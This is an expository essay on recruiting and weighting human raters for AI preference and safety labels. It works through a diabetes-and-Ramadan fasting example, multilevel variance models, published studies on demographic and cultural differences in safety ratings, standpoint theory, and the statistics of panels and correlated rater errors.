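When a rater simply likes the warmer of two replies, there is no hidden fact for criticism to uncover. This seems to be a decisive objection to treating every rating as a claim that needs justifying. Coyne's test leads to the same conclusion, since without an independent or social standard, a rating is evidence only of the preference itself.

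A rating that looks like a matter of taste can rest on a belief. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Presumably, most of them assumed the links worked and didn't click them. A useful test is whether any information would change the rater's mind. If learning that the link is dead would change it, the preference depended on a factual assumption that another rater could have challenged. A preference that no such information would change is taste, and the developer can count it or overrule it but has no grounds for calling it mistaken.

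### Votes and arguments

Meeting Longino's conditions doesn't by itself give a pool of evaluators the right to decide. The conditions can sound democratic because they include public venues and equality, but inquiry and democratic politics have different norms. In inquiry, someone must answer a serious criticism, though it needn't be the person criticised, while a politician may ignore it and face the voters later. An inquirer who keeps repeating an objection that others have answered can lose standing, but a citizen can do the same without losing the vote. Politics needs votes because a society can't wait for everyone to agree before it acts, while inquirers stop arguing when those still involved are persuaded, and may start again when new evidence arrives.

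A majority vote on whether a dose is safe uses a political procedure to settle a factual question. Expelling someone from a citizens' panel because they can't be persuaded makes the opposite mistake, applying a standard for factual inquiry to a political body. A pool could meet all four of Longino's conditions and still have no right to decide for the public, because nobody chose its members to represent the public. Even a perfectly representative pool that had this right could be wrong about whether the dose is safe.

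The contrast is less clear in practice, because citizens also argue about facts, and a developer needs labels before training begins, even if the raters are still arguing. The developer can take a vote to meet the deadline, as long as it records the dissent and reopens the question when someone brings a better argument.

### Three questions about one fast

The panel that compared two replies about diabetes and Ramadan had to answer several questions with one choice. Two of these are questions of fact: whether the doses in the fasting plan are right, and whether this person would be safer with the plan or with the advice not to fast. Coyne says evidence should settle medication doses because designers know no more about them than raters do. Most crowdworkers don't know much about them either, so the developer needs pharmacists and clinicians who treat fasting patients, and people who have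 fasted with diabetes and can describe what patients do after a doctor tells them not to fast. If these people disagree, someone should find out why.

A developer may want to know whether observant Muslims with diabetes would find it disrespectful for a chatbot to tell them to skip the fast. This is a question about a community's views, so the developer should ask a good number of them and report the spread of answers. A clinician's opinion carries no extra weight on this question, and low agreement would not mean that the survey had failed.

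Whether the chatbot should give a fasting plan to someone who has not seen a doctor is a policy question. The facts and the survey are relevant, but they don't determine how much risk a company should help an adult take. The company can make the decision itself and accept the blame if it turns out badly, or it can ask a representative group of the public and commit to following their answer.

Collecting separate ratings for each question costs more than asking which reply is better. The developer must also weigh the answers when they conflict, for instance when patients find the safer reply insulting. Coyne has no formula for this, but he points out that any single reward score already contains such a weighting, and that someone has to decide whether it should come from the designers, the evidence or the public.

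## Testing whether raters' backgrounds predict their ratings

The developer in the fasting case can find pharmacists and people who have fasted with diabetes by asking candidates what they know and what they have done. A cheaper way to get a varied pool is to set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity or country, which crowdwork platforms such as Prolific already record. Quotas are justified if the pool has to represent the public, but if it has to supply evidence, they help only when people in different categories tend to judge the task differently. The developer can test that in a pilot before paying for the full pool.

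### Splitting the variance

In the pilot, raters from every group should score the same items, because otherwise a strict group looks just like a group that happened to get more harmful items. The developer then fits a multilevel model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + group + rater + residual

The item term is how far an item's typical score lies above or below the average. Everyone in a group shares the group term. The rater term is how much stricter or more lenient a person is than the rest of their group. The residual is what remains, including slips and a person's particular reaction to an item. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

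Suppose 60 raters, 30 from each of two countries, score the same 50 replies for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and raters in one country average 0.4 points higher. Each country's average then lies 0.2 from the overall average, so the group variance is 0.2², or 0.04. With invented figures for the other terms, the result might look like this:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.50 | 33% |
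| Group (country) | 0.04 | 3% |
| Individual rater | 0.36 | 24% |
| Residual | 0.60 | 40% |

The reliability of the difference between countries depends mainly on the number of raters. Within a country, a rater's average over 50 replies has a variance of 0.36 + 0.60/50, or 0.372, so the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of √(2 × 0.372/30), about 0.16. A gap of 0.4 is two and a half times that, so chance would rarely produce it. With five raters per country, the standard error would be 0.39, and the developer couldn't distinguish the same gap from chance. With 2,000 per country, even a gap of 0.05 points would be statistically significant, though few people would need to act on a difference that small.

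A reliable gap can therefore be small. Here the variance among people from the same country is nine times the variance between countries. If one rater from each country scores the same reply, the rater from the stricter country gives the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries didn't differ. This calculation treats scores as continuous and normally distributed.

Predicting one person's score is even harder. A prediction based only on which reply was rated will typically be off by 1.00 point, the square root of 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.60. Knowing the rater's country reduces this error to 0.98, while knowing how strict the rater usually is reduces it to 0.77.

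### Counting people rather than ratings

An analyst who leaves out the rater term treats 50 scores from one strict person as if they came from 50 strict people. In the invented pilot, this would shrink the standard error from 0.16 to 0.04 and make even small gaps look certain.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) show how much accounting for individual raters can change the results. They used POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people gave about 13,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. Their first model had a term for each comment but none for each rater. In that model, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.04, which appears to be very strong evidence of a difference. When they added a term for each rater, the estimate barely changed, at 0.19, but the standard error rose to 0.16 and the difference was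 no longer significant. Every other demographic effect that was significant in the first model also lost significance.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.50. It includes both no gap and a gap of half a point, so the result doesn't show that the groups rate alike. With 262 people spread over several ethnic groups and ten age bands, the study was too small to determine whether they do.

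### Group differences in safety ratings

The best-known data on this question come from DICES, which Google researchers built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, note that most projects collect three to five ratings per conversation. For one set of 350 conversations, they collected 123 ratings per conversation from US raters balanced by age and ethnicity, and kept 104 after removing careless raters. For another 990, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The data are still useful for studying raters, even though the chatbot is long out of date.

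Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to both sets, with 252 raters in all. A rater answered 16 to 24 questions about each conversation, and the researchers counted it as unsafe for that rater if any answer was "unsafe". Compared with White raters, South Asian raters were more inclined to flag conversations (an odds ratio of 3.1, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.4) and East Asian raters less (0.53, from 0.36 to 0.77). Older raters flagged fewer than younger ones. (One sentence in the paper has the age effect the other way round, but the tables and the discussion agree.)

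These differences are sizeable, but their cause is less clear. The model had no term for country, and many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so a difference between Indians and Americans would look the same as a difference between ethnic groups.

Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity had no clear effect alone and mattered only in combination with things like gender and the severity of the conversation. They base this on a second model, in which the effect of ethnicity could vary with gender, age, education and the batch of conversations. But in a model like that, the main figure for South Asian raters describes only a baseline case, such as men rating the first batch, so it can't show that South Asian raters as a whole rated like White ones. The gender pattern did differ by ethnicity, with women flagging fewer conversations than men among East Asian raters but more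 among White and South Asian raters. Adding all the combinations barely changed the model's fit, though, and some of the estimates rest on very few people. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education seemed about three times as inclined to flag conversations, but there were only ten Indigenous raters in total, and the interval around that estimate ran from 0.8 to 15.7.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) avoided such tiny groups by recruiting at least 23 people for each of 30 groups, which covered every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. To create the DIVE dataset, the 637 raters who passed the quality checks each scored how harmful they found about 50 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts.

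They report the effects as the probability that a rating from one group is higher than a rating from another, with 0.5 meaning no difference. It was 0.55 for women against men, 0.57 for Black raters against White raters (the widest ethnic gap), and 0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 0.57 would mean a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. All three differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, even the one for age, which is negligible. The gender and Black-White gaps narrowed to 0.52 and 0.53 when the raters judged how harmful other people would find the image. So a developer who asks "is this harmful to you?" should expect bigger group differences than one who asks about people in general.

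### Country and culture

Like most others, both datasets came mostly from people in one or two countries. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They sorted raters into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which places countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. Where possible, they used the country where a rater was born or had lived longest, because recent immigrants may not share the values of their new country.

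For each dataset, they fitted a model with terms for items and raters, then added demographics or cultural zone and measured how much the variance between raters fell. In the invented pilot, adding country would lower this variance from 0.40 to 0.36, or 10%. In the real datasets, the average drop was about 5% for both demographics and cultural zone. Stars mark results that were not statistically significant.

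| What raters judged | Raters | Raters per item | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images (DIVE) | 636 | 32 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 3 | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| Their own chats with AI models (PRISM) | 1,300 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Chats meant to provoke a chatbot (DICES) | 119 | 52 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Hate speech | 505 | 18 | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
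| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 4,300 | 30 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Toxic posts | 1,000 | 26 | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity of harmful topics | 1,400 | 742 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

These percentages are shares of the variance between raters, which is only part of the total variance. The smallest demographic effect, 0.8% in D3CODE, is highly statistically significant because 4,300 people took part, but the largest, 10.5% for hate speech, isn't significant.

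The 18.4% for stereotypes is also hard to interpret, because raters from each culture in that study judged their own set of images. Differences between cultures could therefore come from stricter raters or from worse images. Without that dataset, the average for cultural zone falls to about 3%. PRISM has a related weakness. Its raters came from many countries, but each judged only their own conversations, so two groups might give different scores because they talked to the chatbot about different things.

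Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether culture helps predict ratings once a model includes age, gender and ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets, though the effect was modest on average. One exception was DIVE, whose raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. This is fair evidence that a pool drawn from one country misses some differences in how people rate, even if it is balanced by age and gender.

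### Predicting one person's rating

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps predict individual ratings. They took models that predict each rater's labels for toxic content and added components that learned from everyone in the same demographic group. This did not significantly improve the predictions.

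In a 2025 follow-up, Orlikowski and others fine-tuned a language model on descriptions of the raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model predicted ratings better than one that had only the text, but that the demographic information didn't account for the improvement.

Xu and colleagues thought these systems used demographics badly, and built one that sends each prediction through sub-networks that can specialise in different groups. It made the smallest errors in every demographic group on the largest dataset, toxicity ratings from about 17,000 people, and did well on offensive comments and doctor-patient conversations. On DICES, a fine-tuned language model did better. The system also learned a separate profile of each rater, and between 40% and 92% of the raters in the test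 data had appeared in the training data, so some of its advantage may come from information about individual raters rather than their groups.

Raters' moral values and individual rating behaviour seem to predict their ratings better than demographics do. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for safety labels, and add that both kinds of data are costly to collect on a large scale. Maurer and colleagues found something similar in D3CODE, whose raters had filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. They split the 4,309 raters at random into two halves and analysed each separately. The only rater characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both halves was "care", the importance a person places on protecting vulnerable people from harm.

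In another of their datasets, the strongest predictors of how toxic a rater found a comment were whether the rater was fine with seeing it and whether they thought the site should remove it. Both questions nearly repeat the toxicity question, which makes the result less impressive.

Rating habits are easier to measure than values. If everyone in a pilot scores the same 50 items, the model estimates each person's strictness as a by-product. But strictness isn't a perspective in Longino's sense, because two people can hold the same beliefs about what a patient will do and still differ in how readily they give a 5. A large rater term in a pilot with scores therefore doesn't show that the pool contains many points of view. When raters compare two replies instead of scoring one, a habit of scoring everything high cancels out because it raises both replies equally.

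### Differences on particular items

All the figures so far average over items, so they could hide what the developer most needs to know. Suppose raters in two countries agree on all but four of the fifty replies. Raters in the first country score two of those replies two points higher than raters in the second, and the other two replies two points lower. The countries' averages are then equal and the group variance is zero, even though the labels on those four replies depend on which country's raters the developer asked.

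In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report what looks like strong evidence that raters' backgrounds don't predict their ratings. They had 550 raters judge 2,262 short dilemmas, with ten raters per dilemma. Each rater chose between two actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, and raters from the United States and England both chose it 42% of the time. The largest gap between age groups on empathy was six percentage points. The researchers interpret these results as a sign of some stability across groups.

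The pattern holds for averages over hundreds of dilemmas, which should reassure anyone who feared that, say, younger raters would tilt every answer towards assertiveness. But averages can hide differences between groups on particular kinds of dilemma. If women favoured the empathetic action in dilemmas about work and men favoured it in dilemmas about family, the totals could still match. The raters were also mostly American and English, so the study can't show much about the rest of the world.

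One conversation in DICES shows how far groups can split on a single item. The user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user gets back. Among 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. If panel members voted at their group's rate, a majority of a three-person White panel would label it unsafe about 30% of the time, and a majority of a three-person Black panel about 78% of the time. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate their point, so it isn't typical.

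To gauge how common such items are, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They counted an image if, in at least half of the draws, the group's average rating was above the threshold for "unsafe" and the others' average was not. For Black, Latino and South Asian raters, they counted 24 to 28 of the 450 images concerning bias, or about 6%. Women flagged between 9 and 14 images of each type that men did not.

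Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that only one group of countries would call unsafe. They divided countries into quadrants by the values survey's two scales and estimated the probability that a majority in each quadrant would find a given item unsafe. They called an item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that one quadrant would flag it and the others wouldn't. A comment attacking the Catholic Church qualified, since all five raters from one traditional quadrant found it harmful and none of the eight from a secular quadrant did. Between 11% and 14% of items qualified in five of the six datasets they could analyse this way, though one of the five had only nine usable items, and 3% qualified in the sixth.

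This is a share of all items with enough ratings, including safe ones, though they describe it as the share of unsafe content that a culturally narrow pool could miss. The test is also loose when a quadrant has few raters, and the minimum was three. If exactly half of the people in each of two quadrants consider an item unsafe, and three raters from each quadrant judge it, the item will count as "culturally sensitive" by chance about 22% of the time. With a stricter cutoff, the overall share falls to around 3%. The true figure is uncertain, but even 3% of a large safety dataset is a lot of items.

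If group differences concentrate on certain items, it should be possible to identify those items, so Maurer and colleagues modelled the text and the rater together. They measured over 300 features of each text, such as the number of hateful words, and up to 19 characteristics of each rater, and used a method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own, but hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones. In a dataset on hate speech, scores fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals, so an analysis of age alone would have shown little effect.

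These patterns are fragile, however. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE raters in half, only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, although the texts and guidelines were identical. They also traced one apparent effect of religion to chance, because Hindu raters happened to receive more texts full of slang and misspellings. A developer who searches thousands of combinations will find some that look convincing, and should check them on new raters before basing quotas on them.

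### Planning a pilot

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because the researchers asked different questions of different people. Ethnic groups differ more in how they rate images that may be biased than in how they rate violent or sexual ones. Rastogi and colleagues also chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed, and the DICES conversations were deliberately provocative, so both probably show bigger differences than everyday chatbot conversations would. A pilot should use items from the developer's own task, with extra ones from topics where groups might differ. For the fasting case, that means questions about religious practice as well as ordinary questions about tablets.

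The choice of groups matters as much. In DIVE, Black raters agreed with each other slightly more than with raters outside the group, by a ratio of 1.12. The ratio was 1.39 among the youngest Black raters and 1.06 among the oldest, so one figure for all Black raters describes neither age group well. But the agreement coefficient for DIVE as a whole was only 0.24, so even a ratio of 1.39 leaves plenty of disagreement inside the group. Since every extra attribute multiplies the number of groups, it makes sense to choose a few combinations in advance, give a reason for each, and recruit enough people for each.

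Three ratings per item may be enough for a majority label, but they are too few to show whether two groups rate the item differently. When money is short, Homan and colleagues recommend giving each rater fewer items and each item more raters. A developer could also run the pilot in two steps, first estimating the average differences between groups from a broad set of items, then collecting 20 or 30 ratings per group on the few items that look contentious.

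The pilot should record raters' demographics and also ask whether they have fasted with diabetes or lived with someone who has. This question takes seconds to answer and comes much closer than demographics to measuring the knowledge raters need. If the answer predicts how people judge the two replies, and neither religion nor country improves the prediction, the developer should recruit by experience and drop the quota.

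### What a group difference can show

If men and women, or Americans and Indians, give similar ratings on a task, that counts against using demographic quotas as a stand-in for perspective on that task. It need not weaken the case for diverse pools, because Longino's argument concerns assumptions, and people of the same age, gender and country can disagree about whether a patient will really skip the fast. Where most of the variance lies within groups, a manager who wants different assumptions has to look for them in individual raters.

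Like an agreement coefficient, the variance model cannot detect an assumption that all raters share. If all 60 raters in the pilot believe that the patient can simply skip the fast, they give the fasting plan lower scores, and the model includes this effect in the item term as if it were a property of the reply. Low variance between groups could therefore mean either that backgrounds make no difference or that every group overlooks the same thing.

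A strong effect of raters' backgrounds doesn't show which group is right. Black and White raters judged the lynching conversation differently, but we can't tell from the percentages whether it was unsafe. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more alert to it because of the history of racist violence against Black Americans. If so, they were responding to something many White raters had overlooked, which is a reason to trust their judgment here. Standpoint epistemology gives a general reason to expect such cases, but someone still has to show that it applies to a particular item.

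How the developer should respond to a difference between groups' ratings depends on what the ratings are for. If they are meant to survey a community's views, the difference is part of the finding. If they are meant to judge whether the doses in the fasting plan are safe, the difference is a reason to ask both groups what they know, because one of them, possibly the group that fasts, may be mistaken about the medicine.

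## Choosing who rates

The developer in the fasting case now has to recruit at least a few raters who know that many patients fast regardless of what a doctor or chatbot tells them. It can draw raters at random, set demographic quotas, hire subject experts, or look for people with a relevant standpoint, meaning an understanding of their group's situation that its members have worked out together.

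| Rule | What it secures | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or representative sampling | Each view in roughly its share of the population | Many raters per item, because rare knowledge stays rare | People with direct experience reject a large, stable majority |
| Demographic quotas | A minimum number from each group, enough to compare groups | Extra recruiting for small groups, more with every added category | The pool is balanced on paper, but its members lack the experience the quota was supposed to bring |
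| Subject expertise | Knowledge that lay people rarely have | Higher pay, small numbers and a shared training | Experts agree with each other and patients' outcomes contradict them |
| Relevant standpoint | People who have already discussed what outsiders overlook | Time spent with community groups, and a judgement about who qualifies | Raters repeat one organisation's line, or catch known faults no better than anyone else |

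None of these failures needs to lower an agreement coefficient, and some would raise it.

A developer can follow any of the four rules and call the resulting pool diverse. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three meanings of "diverse". A pool is diverse in the egalitarian sense if groups have equal shares, in the representative sense if their shares match those in a population, and in the normic sense if it departs from the group that usually dominates. For example, a population might have a dominant group of 40% and three other groups of 20% each, one of them marginalised. Pool A draws 60% of its members from the dominant group and none from the marginalised group, while pool B draws 60% from the marginalised group and none from the dominant group. The other two groups each make up 20% of both pools.

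Common egalitarian measures give A and B the same score, because they don't depend on which group is which. Pool A is more representative than B, contrary to what the paper suggests, since two groups' shares are off by 20 points in A and by 40 in B. Pool B is more diverse in the normic sense, so it may be better for finding overlooked facts, though not for polling the public.

### Location and standpoint

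The case for leaning towards marginalised groups comes from standpoint theory, which feminists such as Nancy Hartsock and Dorothy Smith built partly on Marxist ideas in the 1970s and 1980s. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarise it in three theses:

- Situated knowledge: what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation, which shape their evidence and also the concepts and skills they use to judge it.
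- Achievement: people gain a standpoint by reflecting together on the forces that hold a group down, and by resisting them. Belonging to the group is not enough, and outsiders can gain the standpoint by taking part.
- Epistemic advantage: on some subjects, people who have achieved a standpoint often know more, or notice more, than people who haven't.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes a standpoint from a social location. A location is a person's place in a system of power, with the experiences and ideas that come with it. A standpoint adds a critical awareness of how that place affects what people know. She rejects two claims that critics often attribute to standpoint theory: that all members of a group share some essential nature, and that the oppressed automatically know better. Researchers have to find out which locations or standpoints, if any, help with a given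 question.

In the fasting case, the rater whose father has diabetes knows from his family that patients fast against advice. This knowledge comes from his social location. By comparing their experiences, members of a patients' group at a mosque might also have realised that people whose doctors tell them not to fast stop mentioning the fast at appointments and adjust their tablets alone. If so, the advice not to fast has a drawback that no single family could easily see.

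Longino privileges no group in advance and relies on criticism to establish whose objections are good. Standpoint theorists expect that on some subjects the good objections will come disproportionately from certain people, so they think a community should seek those people out. In *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (2010), the philosopher Kristen Intemann argues that the two approaches have converged but still differ on which kind of diversity helps and what role ethical and political values may play. She would merge them, largely on standpoint theory's terms.

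The disagreement about diversity translates easily into a question about whom to recruit. *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (Bueter 2024) explains that Longino looks mainly for people with different values, because a clash of values exposes assumptions, while standpoint theorists look for people with different social positions, because their experience can expose assumptions too. Bueter sees no reason to choose between the two approaches. Someone may doubt that economic inequality is natural because they are committed to equality, or because they have worked hard and stayed poor. Values and social position often go together, but not reliably. For example, two gay people who grew up facing the same prejudice may disagree about whether gay couples should adopt.

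That seems right for rating pools too, but a standpoint is much harder to screen for than a value or an experience. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, where people are more likely to have done the collective thinking. But somebody has to decide which organisations to work with, and a developer's staff may recognise a "critical understanding" mainly in people who already agree with them. A patients' group that campaigns for the right to fast and a clinic that campaigns against unsafe fasting would send very different raters, so it would be wise to ask both.

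Developers can also treat raters unfairly. Bueter describes what the philosopher Carla Fehr calls epistemic free-riding, in which a scientific community benefits from a few marginalised members while keeping them in badly paid, insecure jobs. A developer would be doing much the same if it paid ordinary crowdwork rates for knowledge that a patients' group took years to build.

### Raters who know abuse when they see it

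Most of the evidence on whether such knowledge makes better raters comes from research on hate speech. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Talat compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowdworkers on 6,909 tweets. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. In *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), Denton, Díaz and colleagues cite the study to argue that lived experience can be a form of expertise, as medical training is for someone labelling scans. They add that this expertise does not always follow demographic lines. The activists are an example, since Talat chose them for their knowledge of racism and sexism.

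However, the crowdworkers in that study labelled more tweets as hate speech than the activists did, so the activists' advantage can't simply be that they caught abuse everyone else missed. They may have been better at telling abuse from language that resembles it, such as a slur that members of a group use among themselves. Or activists with a shared theory may label more consistently, which would make their labels easier for a classifier to reproduce whether or not the labels are right.

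Judging which of two raters recognises abuse better requires knowing which posts are abusive, because a count of flags doesn't show how many are correct. Suppose two raters each see 100 abusive posts and 100 harmless ones. One flags 80 of the abusive posts and 40 of the harmless ones, and the other flags 75 and 10. The first rater flags more posts, 120 against 85, and catches slightly more abuse, but a third of those flags are wrong, compared with about 12% of the second rater's.

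The same gap weakens a stronger claim in *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024), that White raters in a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues were far less competent than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. In that study, 291 raters judged 5,188 tweets, and the main finding was that White and non-White raters differed significantly in how they rated tweets on certain racially charged topics. As with the lynching conversation, a difference in ratings shows a difference in competence only if there is independent reason to think one group was right.

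Cercas Curry and colleagues offer a standard that could guide the choice of raters. They distinguish offence, which is a reader's own reaction, from hate, which depends on whether a post uses a stereotype that exists in the surrounding culture. Raters can therefore be wrong about whether a post is hateful. "Women need to be protected" may offend nobody on a panel and still express a stereotype. On this view, the votes of raters who know the stereotype should count for more than the votes of those who don't, even when those who know it are a minority.

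They go too far when they infer from standpoint theory that raters are largely competent only within their own lived experience, whatever their training. Under the achievement thesis, outsiders can learn, and Wylie denies that insiders know automatically. Their more modest practical suggestions are to recruit people with relevant experience and, where that isn't possible, to let raters say that they lack the experience to judge an item. The second suggestion is easy to implement and worth copying, but it only works for raters who know they lack the experience. The two raters who assumed that a patient could skip the fast would not have used this option.

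Raters' local knowledge can matter as much as their identity. Patton and colleagues (2019) compared how graduate students and people from Chicago who knew the city's gangs labelled 1,851 tweets containing images. The labels were meant to help detect aggression and loss among gang-involved young people. The researchers concluded that the work needed the local experts, who understood the slang and the people involved.

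These studies are decent evidence that experience changes what raters notice in abusive language, and weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate. None of them concerns medical advice, so the developer could run its own test by asking pharmacists and patients to agree on twenty replies about fasting, ten with serious faults and ten without. If raters who have lived with the problem catch more of the faulty replies than other raters and don't reject more of the good ones, they are worth the extra cost.

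### The odds that a panel notices

Suppose 12% of the pool can see what is wrong with telling this patient not to fast. If the developer draws panels of five raters at random, 47% of panels (1 − 0.88⁵) will include at least one rater who can see the problem, but these raters will form a majority in only 1.4% of panels.

A bigger panel is more likely to include at least one rater who notices, but less likely to have a majority who do. It takes 24 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one who notices, since 24 is the smallest number *n* for which 0.88ⁿ is below 5%. But a panel of 24 has on average about three such raters, and they would form a majority in fewer than one in a million panels. Random sampling with majority voting will therefore almost always give the wrong label here.

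A demographic quota does better if the category is a good proxy. Suppose 10% of the pool is Muslim, and 60% of the Muslim raters see the problem, as does one in fifteen of the others, perhaps because they work in a clinic. That gives the same 12% overall. If the developer reserves one of the five seats for a Muslim rater and fills the other four with non-Muslim raters, the chance that somebody notices the problem rises from 47% to 70%. All five raters would still miss it 30% of the time, because religion is an imperfect proxy for the relevant experience.

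Asking candidates directly about their experience removes most of that uncertainty. If a screening question identified these raters perfectly, reserving one of five seats for them would guarantee that the panel included one, which random sampling cannot quite do with 24 raters. The developer would have to screen about 167 candidates to find 20 such people, but only once. Real screening questions make mistakes, so two reserved seats would be safer than one.

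None of this changes the result of a majority vote, because four raters still outvote one. A reserved seat is useful only if a lone objection leads to a further step, such as asking the objector a question or referring the case to a pharmacist.

### A hundred raters worth five

The calculations above treat the raters as independent draws from the pool, but their errors may be far from independent, because people who grew up with the same news, schools and doctors tend to be wrong about the same things.

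Suppose each rater's score for a reply is the right score plus an error, that all the errors have the same variance σ², and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of *n* raters is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With *m* independent raters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent raters the pool is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

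| Raters | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

Averaging ratings removes the errors particular to each rater but leaves the errors they all share. If the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) is 0.2, a hundred raters provide about as much information as five independent ones, and adding more raters cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is five.

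Adding a second group with different blind spots raises the limit on how many independent raters a pool can be worth. If errors correlate at 0.2 within each group and not at all between them, ten raters, five from each group, are worth 5.6 independent raters, which is more than a hundred raters from a single group are worth. Real groups will usually share some errors. If the correlation between the groups is 0.1, the ten raters are worth only 4.3 independent ones, but that is still close to what the single group provides with ten times as many raters. The calculation assumes that both groups are equally accurate, so it doesn't justify adding people who know nothing about the subject.

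A developer can't estimate ρ from ordinary ratings alone, because raters also agree when they are right. It has to compare their scores with answers established in some other way, such as patients' outcomes or a check by pharmacists. The estimate will also differ by topic. In the same pool, raters' errors about grammar may be nearly independent while their errors about fasting are almost identical, and an average over all topics would hide this.

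### Does diversity beat ability?

People who want diverse teams often cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, published in 2004 in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. The theorem is about searchers looking for the best of a finite set of answers. Given any answer, each searcher either improves it or gets stuck. When one member of a group gets stuck, the next takes over, and the search ends when nobody can improve the answer.

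Hong and Page assume that no searcher finds the best answer from every starting point, that for every answer except the best, someone can improve it, and that one type of searcher is better on average than all the others. They conclude that a random group from a very large crowd does better than an equally large group of the crowd's best individual performers.

In the proof, the random group does better because a large enough one contains every type of searcher, so it never gets stuck short of the best answer. The top performers in a large enough crowd are all copies of the best type, so they get stuck in the same places. In the previous formula, copies have a correlation of 1, so any number of them counts as one.

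The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem needs a further assumption to be true, and argued that the corrected version does little more than restate Hong and Page's assumptions. She also thought their computer simulations showed the benefit of randomness, which is well known in algorithm design, and did not justify conclusions about human groups. Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity, not randomness, explains the simulated groups' success. That year, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the problem. Groups of high performers can do better when answers close to each other have similar values, so that skill on one problem carries over to the next.

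Thompson is right that the theorem can't justify a hiring policy. It fits rating pools particularly badly, because raters on a panel vote separately and don't take turns improving one answer. The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better answer on seeing it, but in the fasting case the raters disagree about which answer is better.

Even without the theorem, a developer that ranks candidates on one test and hires from the top tends to get people who are good at the same things and miss the same things. It should set a minimum standard, then choose people who know different things from among those who pass.

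### Weighting and removing raters

Every large pool contains people who click at random, and the developer has to remove them without removing useful dissenters. Tempered equality suggests a way to do this, because under it raters can lose standing by ignoring criticism but not by disagreeing with the majority.

The rule covers who has standing to criticise, and it allows labels to be weighted unequally. Longino added the word "tempered" because people differ in ability and in their opportunities to learn. A developer can therefore give a pharmacist's label on an answer about dosage more weight than a layperson's, provided the layperson can still object and get an answer. The weights should depend on the topic, because a pharmacist has no special claim to know what patients do after they leave the clinic.

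Filtering raters by agreement breaks this rule. Suppose a developer checks each rater on 20 items and drops anyone who matches the majority on fewer than 75% of them. Four of the items depend on whether patients will skip a religious fast, and the 12% of raters who know better always dissent on these. They match the majority 90% of the time on the other 16 items, as ordinary raters do on all 20. The filter then removes about 1% of ordinary raters and 49% of those who know better. The share of the pool who know better falls from 12% to 6.6%, and the chance that a random panel of five includes one of them falls from 47% to 29%. The filter still appears to have worked, because agreement in the pool goes up.

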